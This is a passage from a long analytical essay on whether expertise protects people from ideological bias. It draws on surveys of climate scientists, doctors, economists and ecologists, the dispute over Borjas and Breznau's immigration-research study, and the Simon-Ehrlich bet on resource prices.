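*Consensus on consensus* (Cook, Oreskes and colleagues, 2016) compared six earlier studies and found that 90 to 100 percent of publishing climate scientists agreed that humans are causing recent warming. The paper was a reply to Richard Tol, who had argued that the commonly cited figure of 97 percent is unusually high. According to Raw Story's *It's settled*, Tol reached this conclusion by including groups such as the economic geologists in a 2009 survey, only 47 percent of whom agreed. Economic geologists specialize in mineral and fuel deposits, not climate, so their answers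 fit the view that agreement rises with expertise, although ties to the oil and mining industries could also explain them.

None of these surveys compares liberal and conservative scientists, but near-unanimity limits how far apart the two groups can be. All but two of the 153 experts gave the majority answer. If 15 of the experts were conservatives and both dissenters were among them, 87 percent of the conservatives would still have agreed with the majority, 13 points fewer than the other experts. In Kahan's 2014 survey, the political gap among Americans with above-average science comprehension was 77 points.

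This agreement might not come from training. People who doubt that humans are warming the planet may be less likely to become climate scientists, or may leave the field before they have published 20 papers. Reviewers may also be harder on papers that challenge the consensus. But selection is a weaker explanation for meteorologists, whose field existed long before the dispute. Their agreement rose from 64 percent in the 2009 survey to 91 percent ten years later. Retirement could explain the rise only if most of those who left were sceptics, though the two surveys may also have reached different kinds of meteorologist.

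Identity protection could also produce a consensus, because members of a profession want one another's respect. A climate scientist who came to doubt the consensus might lose as much goodwill at work as a refinery worker who came to accept it. But a climate scientist who showed with good data that the consensus was wrong would become famous, and colleagues who build on her work have a reason to look for her mistakes. These incentives don't make a field infallible, but they give its members a personal reason to care about accuracy, which Kahan thinks ordinary people lack.

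### Scientists in other fields

Biologists and chemists don't seem to divide over the climate as judges do, which suggests that protection doesn't depend entirely on training in the disputed subject. In *The climate change consensus extends beyond climate scientists*, Carlton, Perry-Hill and colleagues (2015) surveyed biophysical scientists at large American universities in the Big Ten group and found that 92 percent thought humans were contributing to rising temperatures. Time reports that only 698 of the 2,000 scientists approached replied, so people who accept climate science may have been more willing to take part. The question was also easier to agree with than the one Myers and colleagues asked, because it described human activity as a significant cause rather than the main one.

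The scientists in the minority differed from the majority in their cultural and political values, and also disagreed with them about basic facts such as the effect of carbon dioxide on the climate. According to Purdue University's release *Purdue study* (2015), values appeared to influence these scientists less than earlier studies had found for the public, but more than Linda Prokopy, one of the researchers, had expected. The release doesn't give the size of the effect.

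Scientists who got more of their climate information from research papers were more certain that humans are warming the planet. Reading the research may have persuaded them, or scientists who were already convinced may have read more of it. Either way, a chemist can assess a climate paper better than a judge can, and knows more about how a field checks its results. So scientific training may give some protection in neighbouring fields, although the survey can't separate the effect of training from the politics of the people who become scientists.

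### Doctors and party politics

Doctors share a long and fairly uniform training, but they still divide by party over some of the care they give. *Democratic and Republican physicians provide different care on politicized health issues* (Hersh and Goldenberg, 2016) matched the names of more than 20,000 primary care doctors in 29 American states to voter registration records, then sent a sample of the doctors nine descriptions of patients. Three of these concerned the politicized issues of marijuana, abortion and the storage of guns at home.

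Republican doctors were more worried than Democratic doctors about drug use and abortion, and Democratic doctors were more worried about guns. The two groups also proposed different treatment. Relias Media reports that Republican doctors were twice as likely as Democratic doctors to discourage a patient who had had abortions from having more. But doctors from the two parties gave similar answers on depression, alcohol abuse and obesity, according to HealthDay's *Political Views May Influence Doctors' Advice, Decisions* (2016). These differences are therefore unlikely to come from Republicans and Democrats practising medicine differently in general.

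Doctors with different politics may also see different patients. To reduce this problem, the researchers included many Democrats and Republicans who worked in the same practice (Infectious Disease News, 2016). But they asked doctors what they would do rather than what they had done. They also could not include doctors in states where voters don't register by party (Associated Press, *Survey*, 2016).

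The study shows that medical training doesn't remove political differences, but it doesn't show whether training reduces them, because there was no comparison with the public, as there was for judges, or between more and less expert doctors. The differences may have little to do with medical facts. Two doctors can agree about the medical risks of an abortion and still disagree about whether to discourage one, because medicine doesn't settle whether abortion is wrong. Advice about guns is closer to an ordinary medical question, since it depends partly on how many injuries a locked cabinet prevents. But a doctor who gives such advice will hardly ever find out whether it prevented a shooting.

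### Nuclear waste and political forecasts

Scientists can divide by field and employer as well as by party. For *Politics and Scientific Expertise* (1993), Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith surveyed scientists about the risks of nuclear waste. Life scientists saw more risk than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Scientists at universities and in state or local government saw more risk than those who worked for federal bodies, private laboratories or business.

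The difference between disciplines could be reasonable. A biologist knows more about what radiation does to the body, and an engineer knows more about how well a container holds it in, so each may give more weight to the part of the problem she understands. The difference between employers is harder to explain by differences in knowledge. Employers may influence what their scientists believe, but scientists who consider nuclear power safe may also be more willing to work for companies that depend on it. A single survey can't establish whether the belief or the job came first.

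The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reports that specialists predicted events in their own area no better than experts from other areas did. He also divided the experts into "hedgehogs," who explain most events with one big idea, and "foxes," who draw on many ideas and are readier to admit mistakes. Hedgehogs were less accurate and did particularly badly on long-range forecasts in their own specialty.

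Tetlock's explanation is that knowledge gives hedgehogs more material for defending their big idea. An expert who expects a government to fall can list many reasons why it will, and if it survives, she knows enough to argue that it nearly fell. Tetlock also asked experts in advance how much they would change their minds if events went against them. When their predictions failed, hedgehogs in particular changed their minds less than they had said they would. This is a better sign of bias than disagreement alone, because the experts fell short of a standard they had set themselves.

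Two hedgehogs with opposed big ideas could therefore move further apart as they learn more. But they are committed to a theory, and whether an expert was on the left or the right made little difference to accuracy. So Tetlock's results show that expertise can make a commitment harder to give up, but they don't show that the commitment has to be political.

### What protection seems to depend on

The table compares these groups on three conditions that might protect experts. The classification is rough and, for some groups, open to dispute.

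| | Inside their training? | Shared method? | Fast, clear feedback? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges on the two legal cases | Yes | Yes | No | No sign of division by worldview |
| Judges on climate and marijuana | No | No | No | Divided by worldview |
| Climate scientists on the cause of warming | Yes | Yes | Limited | Nearly unanimous |
| Other scientists on the cause of warming | Partly | Mostly | No | Broad agreement, but values matter |
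| Doctors on guns, abortion and marijuana | Partly | Partly | No | Divided by party |
| Scientists on nuclear waste | Partly | Differs by discipline | No | Divided by discipline and employer |
| Political forecasters in their specialty | Yes | No | Rarely | Specialists no more accurate |

Most of the results fit the idea that training protects experts on questions it covers. Tetlock's experts are an exception. They were forecasting events in their own specialty, but they had no agreed method for deciding whose forecast was better supported. Judges, by contrast, have rules for interpreting statutes, and climate scientists have measurements and models that others can check.

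Fast, clear feedback should help experts correct their mistakes. A weather forecaster who predicts rain finds out the next day whether she was right. But judges and climate scientists get little feedback of this kind and still converge, so it can't be essential for agreement. They do get plenty of feedback from colleagues. Teachers and courts show law students which arguments other lawyers accept, and reviewers do the same for scientists.

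Feedback from colleagues can make experts agree without making them right. This matters less in law, where the correctness of an interpretation depends largely on whether competent lawyers accept it, than in science, where a whole field can agree and be mistaken. The experiment on judges shows that people with different values can learn to reach the same answers, but it is weaker evidence that their training would lead them to the truth about a physical risk.

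A fourth condition is selection into the field, which, unlike the others, can produce agreement without changing anyone's mind. If most people who join a field already share a view, their agreement is little indication of how well they would handle unwelcome evidence. A field that recruits from two opposed camps could stay divided even if its training worked well. To separate the effects of selection from those of training, researchers would have to question students when they enter a field and again years later, including those who have left.

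A study within one profession could also show whether training protects experts on every question it covers or only on those with an agreed method. Researchers could ask doctors how much a gun in the home raises the risk of suicide, and then what they would advise a patient who owns one. If Democratic and Republican doctors agreed on the risk but not on the advice, their training would be protecting their medical beliefs while leaving room for their values. If they also disagreed on the risk, and the best-informed doctors disagreed most, the pattern would match the public's on climate change.

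## Do economists divide along ideological lines?

Economists learn much the same theory and statistics wherever they train, and they often analyse the same public data. They also study issues that political parties fight over, such as taxes, the minimum wage and immigration. If shared methods protect experts from ideology, left-wing and right-wing economists should agree about what a policy does, even when they disagree about whether to adopt it.

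Economists can lose friends over their findings, like Kahan's imaginary refinery worker. David Card concluded from his research that raising the minimum wage would have only a minor effect on employment. In a 2006 interview quoted in *Who said or what said?* (Javdani and Chang, 2023), Card said he had since avoided the subject partly because "it cost me a lot of friends". Some of them thought he had betrayed economics as a whole. Pressure to be loyal to a profession, rather than a party, could push economists towards a common view as easily as it could split them into two camps.

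### The Chicago panel

The best-known evidence of agreement comes from a panel of leading economists run by the University of Chicago's business school. According to the Chicago Maroon, the school chose members from seven prestigious economics departments for their policy expertise and their geographic and political diversity. In a weekly survey, they said whether they agreed with a statement, disagreed or were uncertain, and how confident they were.

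*Views among Economists* (Gordon and Dahl, 2013) found broad agreement in the panel's answers. On average, 6 percent of the 41 members disagreed with the consensus answer to a question and about 25 percent were uncertain, according to *Consensus in economics and biology* (Collins, 2013).

Members disagreed much more often on questions with little published research than on questions with a lot. Gordon and Dahl expected this. They argue that economists disagree while the evidence on a question is thin and converge as it accumulates, perhaps sooner if they work in the relevant area. On this view, disagreement shrinks as knowledge grows, as the deficit model predicts. But this comparison is between questions rather than people, and economists may have written most about the questions that are easiest to settle.

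Gordon and Dahl also looked for liberal and conservative camps and found none. No group of members regularly agreed with one another and disagreed with everyone else.

Critics doubt that 41 people from a few elite departments can represent the profession. The blog post *An Amazing Consensus among Economists* cites a wider survey of economics professors in which only 49.3 percent opposed raising the minimum wage. Professors who voted Democratic and those who voted Republican gave similar average answers to some of the survey's questions, but very different ones to many others.

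More recent surveys have also found less agreement than Gordon and Dahl did. According to Javdani and Chang, a 2019 survey of Dutch economists by Hendrik van Dalen found a clear lack of consensus and showed that personal values significantly influenced the economists' judgements. Javdani and Chang's own survey, run in 2017 and 2018, found wide disagreement about most of its 15 statements. But how much economists seem to agree depends heavily on what they are asked. Javdani and Chang deliberately chose dense statements open to interpretation, while the Chicago panel answered narrower questions.

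### Politics within the consensus

In 2016, Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy reanalysed the Chicago panel's answers with a different statistical model. According to Javdani and Chang, the three researchers accepted that the panel's members agreed on many issues, but found a consistent ideological dimension in their answers. Members were further apart on this dimension if they differed in party or department, and closer together if they had similar informal social networks.

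The two readings of the panel conflict less than they seem to. Gordon and Dahl looked for separate camps, which would not form just because left-leaning members were slightly more likely to answer one way. The link with departments and social networks may also reflect what economists read and whom they trust rather than party loyalty.

Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2022) identified economists who had donated to political campaigns or signed political petitions, then trained a computer program to predict this behaviour from the wording of their academic articles. The program could do so even within narrow fields of research, so it wasn't relying only on a tendency for conservatives to specialize in certain subjects. Its predictions also correlated with how liberal or conservative the Chicago panel members' answers were.

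Their most important result concerns elasticities, which measure how strongly one quantity responds to another. If people report 0.5 percent less income when the share they keep after tax falls by 1 percent, the elasticity is 0.5. A higher figure would make high taxes look more costly. According to Javdani and Chang's account of an earlier version of the paper, economists' predicted politics correlated with the size of the policy-relevant elasticities they reported. So the division extends to estimates of fact, where shared methods should do the most to produce agreement.

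The correlation between economists' politics and their findings doesn't show that the politics came first. An economist who repeatedly finds that taxes discourage work has a reason to become more conservative. A paper's wording also depends partly on its results, so the comparison is fairest when researchers predict an author's politics from her other papers.

Disagreement about policy alone would be weaker evidence of bias. Two economists might both expect a higher minimum wage to raise the pay of a million workers and put ten thousand others out of work, yet disagree about whether to raise it because one cares more about the lost jobs. In 1998, Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba published a survey of labour and public economists' numerical estimates of such effects, their values and their views on policy. Javdani and Chang cite it among the evidence that economists' values affect their policy views.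 If economists differ only over values, neither side has misread the evidence, and more research on a policy's effects won't bring them together.

Economists divide more sharply in public petitions. In a 2019 study of petitions, Beyer and Pühringer found that politically engaged American economists divided much as the country's politicians do. But signers have chosen to take a side in public, so petitions probably make the whole profession look more divided than it is.

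### Whose name is on the statement?

Javdani and Chang tested whether economists judge an argument by who made it. They recruited 2,425 economists in 19 countries, most of them academics with doctorates, and asked how strongly they agreed with 15 statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Everyone read the same statements, but the researchers randomly varied the name attached to them. Some participants saw a mainstream author and others saw a less mainstream one, usually further to the left. One of the two attributions was false. A third group saw no names.

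For example, one statement was that the hurdles women face in economics are very real. Some participants saw it attributed to Carmen Reinhart, a mainstream economist, and others to Diane Elson, a left-leaning economist and sociologist. Men's agreement was 0.175 points lower when the name was Elson's, while women's hardly differed.

Across all 15 statements, changing the named author from a mainstream to a less mainstream one lowered agreement by 0.26 points from an average of 3.6, or 7.3 percent. This is equivalent to about one in four economists moving down a step, such as from "agree" to "neutral". Removing the name lowered agreement by 0.41 points, or 11.3 percent.

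A less mainstream name therefore did better than no name, and economists seem to have given these authors some credit, but less than they gave mainstream ones. The comparison with the third group is imperfect, however, because the researchers told its members that they had left out the names so that people would judge the content alone, which may have made them more critical.

Javdani and Chang attribute the effect of removing names to authority bias, the tendency to believe a statement because an authority made it. They attribute the effect of switching names mainly to ideology, because that effect depended on the participant's politics. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much less participants agreed with a statement after each change than when it carried a mainstream name.

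| Participant's politics | Less mainstream name | No name |
|---|---|---|
| Far left | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Left | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Centre | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Right | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Far right | 0.36 | 0.39 |

Economists on the far left trusted mainstream and less mainstream authors almost equally, while those on the far right trusted less mainstream authors little more than unnamed ones. Removing the author's name had a similar effect whatever the economists' politics.

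Javdani and Chang argue that this can't be explained by mainstream authors being more reliable, because economists of every political outlook should then have marked down the others by the same amount. But economists can reasonably differ over who is reliable, as Anna and Ben did over the agency's warnings. An economist who has read a Marxist colleague's work and found it careless can give that colleague's next claim less weight without being biased, and one who found it persuasive can give it more.

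Ordinary reasoning about sources might also explain the largest fall, about half a standard deviation, which came on the statement most critical of mainstream economics. Javdani and Chang take this as another sign of ideology, but criticism of a field is more informative when it comes from someone with no obvious motive to make it. A mainstream economist who says her own field has gone wrong has likely been persuaded by evidence, while a lifelong critic would probably say so anyway.

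Switching the named author made no clear difference for three statements. Javdani and Chang suggest that the paired authors were too close ideologically for the switch to matter. That is plausible for Dani Rodrik and Paul Krugman, but less so for Friedrich Hayek and Sigmund Freud.

At the end of the survey, 82 percent of participants said that people should reject an argument only on the basis of its substance. Economists on the right were more likely to say so than those on the far left (87 against 74 percent), although switching the name affected those on the right more. Like Tetlock's forecasters, the participants fell short of a standard they had set themselves. The contradiction is only partial, because moving from "agree" to "neutral" isn't the same as rejecting an argument, but it suggests that many economists don't notice how much a name influences them.

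The sample may not represent the profession. About 15 percent of the economists Javdani and Chang approached took part, by a rough estimate that they consider too low. The names each economist saw were chosen at random, so the experiment is still good evidence that names changed these economists' answers, but it is weaker evidence that ideology was the reason.

### Seventy-one teams and one dataset

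A researcher's politics might also affect her results. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) looked for this effect in an earlier experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams analysed the same survey data. The teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes such as health care and housing. Before they began, each researcher said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed.

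Every team first reproduced a published study that had found no effect, then extended the analysis as it thought best. Together, they produced 1,253 estimates of how much support changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. These estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

The experiment's organizers, including Breznau, had concluded that researchers' characteristics did not explain the differences. Borjas and Breznau argue that this analysis hid the effect of ideology by controlling for each team's statistical choices. If ideology influences results through those choices, comparing only teams that made the same choices removes the effect.

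Their new analysis did not control for the choices. The table's first two rows are in percentage points. The third shows the average score, in standard deviations from the mean, that other participants gave each team's methods without knowing the team's identity or results.

| | Anti-immigration teams (9) | Moderate teams (31) | Pro-immigration teams (31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimated effect on support | -1.9 | -0.8 | +1.4 |
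| Difference from moderate teams, with controls | -5.7 | 0 | +2.7 |
| Average score for methods | 0.03 | 0.35 | -0.33 |

With controls for the researchers' disciplines, skills and experience, the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams was about 8.5 points (p = 0.008). Peers also rated both kinds of team lower than moderate teams for their methods. Borjas and Breznau point out that reviewers may have preferred conventional methods, so the ratings don't prove the moderates were right.

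Five choices seemed to matter most:

- whether to combine the questions about different programmes into one score
- whether to measure immigration by the number of immigrants in a country or by the number arriving
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for the grouping of respondents by country and year
- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the survey's 2016 wave

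Borjas and Breznau calculated the average result for each combination of choices and estimated that differences in these choices account for about two-thirds of the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams. That share may be too high, because if only one team used a particular combination, the average for that combination is the team's own result, and the choices will appear to account fully for what the team found.

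Experiments on the public often can't separate the effect of identity from that of earlier beliefs about the facts. In this experiment, the researchers had also said beforehand whether they thought immigration reduces support for social programmes. According to the *Supplementary Materials* to Borjas and Breznau's paper, these expectations were almost unrelated to the researchers' views on immigration policy and did not significantly predict their results. If the main finding were secure, this would mean that the teams were finding what they wanted to be true rather than what they expected.

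### A dispute over four teams

The main finding is not secure. The paper appeared in *Science Advances* in January 2026. Later that year, in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reported that they could reproduce its numbers but that the link with ideology depended on a coding error. Borjas and Breznau had classified disciplines in a way that effectively excluded four teams, whose 80 estimates went against the ideology hypothesis. With these teams restored, the link was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared when Auspurg and Brüderl used the outcome measure and weighting from the organizers' original paper.

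If only one team has a particular mix of disciplines, a regression that controls for discipline gives that mix its own baseline, which exactly matches the team's average result. This leaves no gap between the average and the baseline for ideology to explain, so the team can't affect the estimated link between ideology and results, even though its data are still in the regression.

The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* describes another of Auspurg and Brüderl's objections, that the simple link between ideology and results is close to zero and becomes significant only after the regression controls for discipline. This pattern is possible but rare enough to need a theoretical justification, which they say Borjas and Breznau's paper lacks. They ran 84 versions of the analysis and found a significant link in only three, all of which kept the paper's main choices.

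Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, reply that there was no coding error and that the criticism does not require them to change their conclusions. In their original paper, they defend controlling for discipline, arguing that a researcher's field may shape both her politics and her methods. They had also run 883 versions of their own analysis and found a link in 88 percent at the lenient threshold of p < 0.10.

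The two totals don't settle the matter, because each side chose which versions to run, and hundreds of versions can share the same flaw. The dispute illustrates the original experiment's finding that competent researchers can reach opposite conclusions from the same data. But a result that depends on how the analysts classify four teams is weak evidence. Borjas and Breznau call their evidence exploratory and note that only nine teams opposed immigration.

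It is also unclear which result a researcher who favours immigration would want. A commenter on the blog post mentions libertarians who support immigration partly because they hope it will reduce support for social programmes. Even a secure finding would be weak evidence about economists, since 55 percent of the researchers were sociologists and 27 percent were political scientists.

### Seniority and specialization

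None of these studies tests whether the political gap is wider among senior economists or specialists in the disputed subject. Several contain hints, but the hints conflict.

In the Chicago panel, younger members were somewhat more likely than older ones to dissent, but Gordon and Dahl's *Views among economists* reports that the younger members did not dissent on the same questions as one another. If anything, the age difference suggests that agreement grows with seniority. It could also reflect who gets invited, since all the members were already prominent. Young economists may earn a place by challenging received views that older members may have helped to form.

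Javdani and Chang found that switching to a less mainstream name had the largest effect on macroeconomists (0.33 standard deviations) and public economists (0.31), and a much smaller one on economists who study the history of economic thought, methodology or alternative approaches (0.11). Macroeconomics and public economics include some of the most politically disputed questions in the profession. But the comparison between fields doesn't show whether a name influences macroeconomists more on questions about macroeconomics than on other questions. The effect on historians of thought may also be smaller because they have read less mainstream authors and so respect them more.

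The effect of a name was also larger for people who had studied economics as undergraduates (0.25 standard deviations) than for those who had studied mathematics or statistics (0.16). Longer training in economics might make people more attached to its mainstream, or people who already liked the mainstream might have chosen economics earlier. Even if training is responsible, it could be moving left-wing and right-wing students in the same direction. Javdani and Chang cite a 2005 survey by David Colander, who argued that graduate training makes economics students more conservative.

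The strongest hint comes from the immigration experiment, where moderate teams had the least experience researching the topic and pro-immigration teams had the most. Experience driving people away from the middle would produce this pattern, but people with strong feelings about immigration are also more likely to choose to study it. Borjas and Breznau controlled for experience, which doesn't test whether ideology had more effect on experienced teams. Such a test would reveal little anyway, because only nine teams were anti-immigration.

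Javdani and Chang's data would allow a better test. They recorded each economist's politics, field and date of doctorate, and have over 36,000 ratings. They could check whether left-wing and right-wing economists differ more in how they respond to the name attached to a statement as years since the doctorate increase, or when the statement falls within their own field. Their article uses the date of the doctorate only as a control. Even a clear result would concern trust in authors, not beliefs about what a tax or a minimum wage does. To study those beliefs, researchers would have to ask specialists and other economists for the same numerical estimates and compare the political gap in each group.

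## Why have economists and ecologists disagreed about resource limits for so long?

Economists and ecologists have argued for more than fifty years about whether shortages of natural resources will end economic growth. Unlike left-wing and right-wing economists, they do not share the same training.

### From a computer model to a bet

The modern dispute began in 1972 with *The Limits to Growth*, a report commissioned by the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with long-term global problems. The report presented a computer model in which population and industry grow exponentially while using up a finite stock of resources. In simulations that continued the trends of the time, the economy collapsed within about a century.

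Economists such as Robert Solow and William Nordhaus objected that models of this kind left out prices. If copper becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives mining companies a reason to look for more and manufacturers a reason to use less. The economist Julian Simon went further in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981). He argued that the most important resource is human inventiveness, which need not run out.

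Simon challenged anyone who disagreed to name a raw material and a date more than a year away, and he would bet that its inflation-adjusted price would fall. Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who had predicted disaster in *The Population Bomb* (1968), accepted with John Harte and John Holdren. They chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten and, on paper, bought $200 worth of each at the prices of 29 September 1980. Simon would pay them the difference if the basket was worth more than $1,000 after inflation ten years later, and they would pay him if it was worth less.

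All five metals became cheaper in real terms, and the basket lost about 58 percent of its value. Simon received a cheque from Ehrlich for $576.07 in the autumn of 1990, with no note, according to *The Bet*, Weeks's (2014) review of a book by the historian Paul Sabin.

*Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) tested whether Simon had been lucky by running the same bet for every possible starting year since 1900.

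| | 10-year bets | 25-year bets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of periods, 1900 to 2008 | 99 | 84 |
| Share that Ehrlich would have won | 61.6% | 59.5% |
| Average real gain in the basket's price | 12.8% | 15.0% |

The 1980s were among the 15 worst of the 99 periods for Ehrlich. Kiel and colleagues conclude that he would usually have won, and "by a wide margin". But their figures don't support his view of scarcity much better than Simon's. A gain of 12.8 percent in ten years is about 1.2 percent a year. If prices had climbed steadily at that rate, they would have risen about 35 percent over the 25-year bets, not 15. Prices seem instead to have swung up and down around a slight upward drift.

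The 99 periods also overlap heavily, so they contain only about ten separate decades. An earlier analysis that Kiel and colleagues mention compared ten separate decades and found that Simon would have won five of them by large margins and would also have won a bet on the whole century. The winner depends heavily on the starting year. According to figures quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Revisiting Simon-Ehrlich* (2010), Simon would have won eight of the ten bets that began in the 1980s but only four of those that began in the 1990s. The 2008 end date also favours Ehrlich, because the last ten-year period was his best.

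### Why neither side changed its mind

Meadows (1991), a newspaper column by a co-author of *The Limits to Growth*, quotes Ehrlich as saying that "the bet doesn't mean anything". Ehrlich compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says things are going well as he passes the tenth floor.

Around the same time, the climatologist Hugh Ellsaesser, a sceptic about global warming, also lost a bet, within six months of taking it. The climate scientist James Hansen had wagered $100 that one of the years 1990 to 1992 would be the warmest on record by three different measures. Like the pessimist who lost the bet about resources, Ellsaesser dismissed his defeat, saying that Hansen had "lucked out" and that the result didn't change his opinion.

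Ehrlich's side had some reason to discount his lost bet on metal prices, because one bet is weak evidence. Suppose he was 90 percent sure that resources were running short. He might have thought that metal prices had a 40 percent chance of falling over ten years if he was right, and a 60 percent chance if he was wrong. By Bayes' rule, losing should then have lowered his confidence only slightly, to 86 percent. But if metal prices aren't evidence about scarcity at all, winning the bet wouldn't have supported his view either.

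Ehrlich's side also had a good case that prices are a poor measure. Metals were unusually expensive in 1980 because an oil crisis had raised the cost of producing them, and cartels, governments and speculators also affect prices. Lawn (2010) argues in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet* that prices show how scarce one resource is relative to others, not how much of it is left. If every metal were running out at the same rate, none would have to become more expensive than the others. Meadows reports the view that Ehrlich should have bet on something physical, such as the quality of mined ore.

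In 1995, Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider proposed a bet on 15 trends over ten years, mostly physical measures such as temperature, carbon dioxide and the area of fertile cropland per person. *Care to Wager Again?* records that Simon refused, saying it was like betting on the state of the running track when the question was how fast the athletes would run. He would have lost on 11 of the 15 trends, but he could have replied that some of them are not bad news. For example, a country may need less cropland per person because its farms have become more productive.

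Each man therefore wanted to bet on what his own field measures. Simon cared about what people could afford, and Ehrlich about the condition of the natural systems they depend on. Both could be right for decades if people grow richer while those systems deteriorate. Kestenbaum (2014) reports that Sabin worries the bet made the public debate worse by setting predictions of certain catastrophe against a promise that everything would be fine.

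### Can machines replace nature?

*Care to Wager Again?* presents the two views as mutually exclusive: either natural limits strictly constrain people, or human creativity can find ways around them. In economic theory, this is a matter of degree. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If resources become 1 percent more expensive relative to capital (such as machines and buildings), and firms respond by using 2 percent less of them per unit of capital, the elasticity is 2.

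The simplest formula that includes this elasticity, *s*, gives capital and resources equal weight:

output = (½ × capital^r + ½ × resources^r)^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

Every quantity is measured relative to today, so 1 means today's level. When *s* is 1, the formula becomes the square root of the product of capital and resources. The table shows output after three changes.

| Elasticity | Capital up 10%, resources down 10% | Capital doubles, resources halve | Capital ×10, resources fall to a tenth |
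|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.997 | 1.125 | 3.03 |
| 1 | 0.995 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.990 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and resources is 2, an economy that doubles its capital while its resources halve produces 12.5 percent more. If the elasticity is 0.5, it produces 20 percent less, and no amount of extra capital would raise its output above today's level. Simon's optimism requires a high elasticity, or inventions that let people produce more from the same inputs. Ehrlich's warnings make sense if the elasticity is low, at least for the things he cared about most. These figures are calculated with equal weights on capital and resources, which exaggerate how much most economies spend on raw materials but make the contrast easy to see.

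Past data don't settle the value, partly because the three economies differ by less than 1 percent after a small change (first column). A difference that small is easy to miss among recessions, wars and measurement errors. The economies differ clearly only after large falls in resources, which the world economy as a whole has not yet experienced. It has mostly used more resources as it has accumulated more capital.

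Invention also makes the elasticity hard to measure. When manufacturers use less copper per dollar of output, they may have replaced it with equipment that already existed, or someone may have invented a better product. Production figures look much the same in both cases, but only the first is evidence of a high elasticity.

Many well-known examples of substitution also involve replacing one natural resource with another. Food companies switched from tin to aluminium and plastic, which shows that tin is replaceable, but not that capital can replace resources in general. Some resources may be easier to replace than others. Fibre-optic cable can replace copper wire, but it is hard to see what could replace a stable climate. Economists can estimate an elasticity for metals from their market prices, but the climate and most ecosystems have no market price, so the data are poorest for the resources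 that worry ecologists most.

### What surveys of the two fields show

Climate change moved the dispute from metals to the damage a warmer planet would do. Nordhaus (1994), in *Expert opinion on climate change*, interviewed 19 natural and social scientists about warming's likely economic cost. Their estimates varied widely, and natural scientists expected far more damage than mainstream economists did. The gap was clear, though 19 people are too few to give a precise figure for either field.

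A gap like this makes it hard to say what "the experts" think. According to Howard and Sylvan (2016), the economist Robert Pindyck proposed in 2015 that the American government stop using models to estimate the harm done by a tonne of carbon dioxide and use the average expert opinion instead. Suppose economists put the harm at $50 and natural scientists at $300. The average would be $112.50 on a panel with three economists for every scientist, and $175 on an evenly split panel. *The appallingly bad neoclassical economics of climate change* (2020) makes the related complaint that economists' surveys diluted scientists' extreme warnings with economists' optimism.

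Economists who study the climate have since become more worried. In 2015, New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity surveyed economists who had published on climate change in leading journals. On average, they expected warming to cost about 10 percent of global GDP in the scenario they were given, far more than in older surveys, according to Sustainable Brands' *Economists Say Climate Impacts Will Be Worse Than Previously Believed*. A larger survey by the Institute for Policy Integrity (2021) found wide agreement among 738 economists that reaching net-zero emissions by mid-century would probably be worth the cost. Neither survey included natural scientists, so they can't show how far the gap between the fields has closed.

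*Public and Scientific Opinion on Climate Policy, Economic Growth and the Environment* (Drews 2016) reports the broadest comparison, a 2015 survey that asked 814 researchers in seven fields about economic growth. Their answers roughly separated growth economists, environmental economists and economists in other areas from environmental scientists, environmental social scientists and ecological economists, who treat the economy as part of a finite natural world. The table shows how four of these groups answered two questions about rich countries.

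| | Growth will never end | Median growth rate that governments should aim for |
|---|---|---|
| Growth economists | 56% | 2% |
| Environmental economists | 50% | 2% |
| Ecological economists | 20% | 1% |
| Environmental scientists | 20% | 1% |

Opinions varied somewhat less on a more concrete question. The surveyed researchers read that emissions per unit of GDP had fallen by less than 1.5 percent a year since 1970, and would have to fall by at least 4.4 percent a year to keep warming below 2°C while the economy grew. Sixty-one percent thought the world was unlikely to achieve both. Even the most optimistic groups, growth economists and economists in non-environmental areas, gave a median answer between "unlikely" and "about an even chance". *Scientists' views on economic growth versus the environment* (2017), the published version of the study, notes that researchers were more sceptical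 about growth when asked about this target than when asked about the environment in general.

Only 12 percent of the researchers the survey reached took part. *whither economics* (2017), on the blog mereconomics, gives a rate of 22 percent among authors from one environmental economics journal. Drews suspects some researchers took part to express discontent with mainstream economics, so the comparison between fields is more trustworthy than the overall totals.

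King, Savin and Drews surveyed 789 people who had published on climate policy in late 2021 for *Shades of green growth scepticism among climate policy researchers*. They placed 27 percent in a "green growth" group, which favours continued growth, and 28 percent in a "degrowth" group, which wants rich countries to shrink production and consumption. The other 45 percent were in an "agrowth" group, which would ignore GDP as a goal. Economists and engineers favoured green growth most. Natural scientists were spread fairly evenly across the three groups, and most other social scientists were sceptical of green growth.

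King and colleagues sorted people by their responses to three statements, such as that growth is essential for improving people's life satisfaction. None of the statements was about whether an economy can grow while its emissions fall fast enough. Someone who thinks that extra income no longer makes rich countries happier could therefore count as a sceptic of green growth while believing that green growth is possible. About 5 percent of the researchers contacted replied, so the exact shares deserve little weight.

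### Training, selection, values or evidence?

Training is an obvious explanation for the disagreement. Economics students learn case after case in which a shortage raised prices and people adapted, while ecology students learn about animal populations that outgrew their food supply and crashed. Both kinds of case are real, but they lead students to expect different outcomes when the world economy runs short of something.

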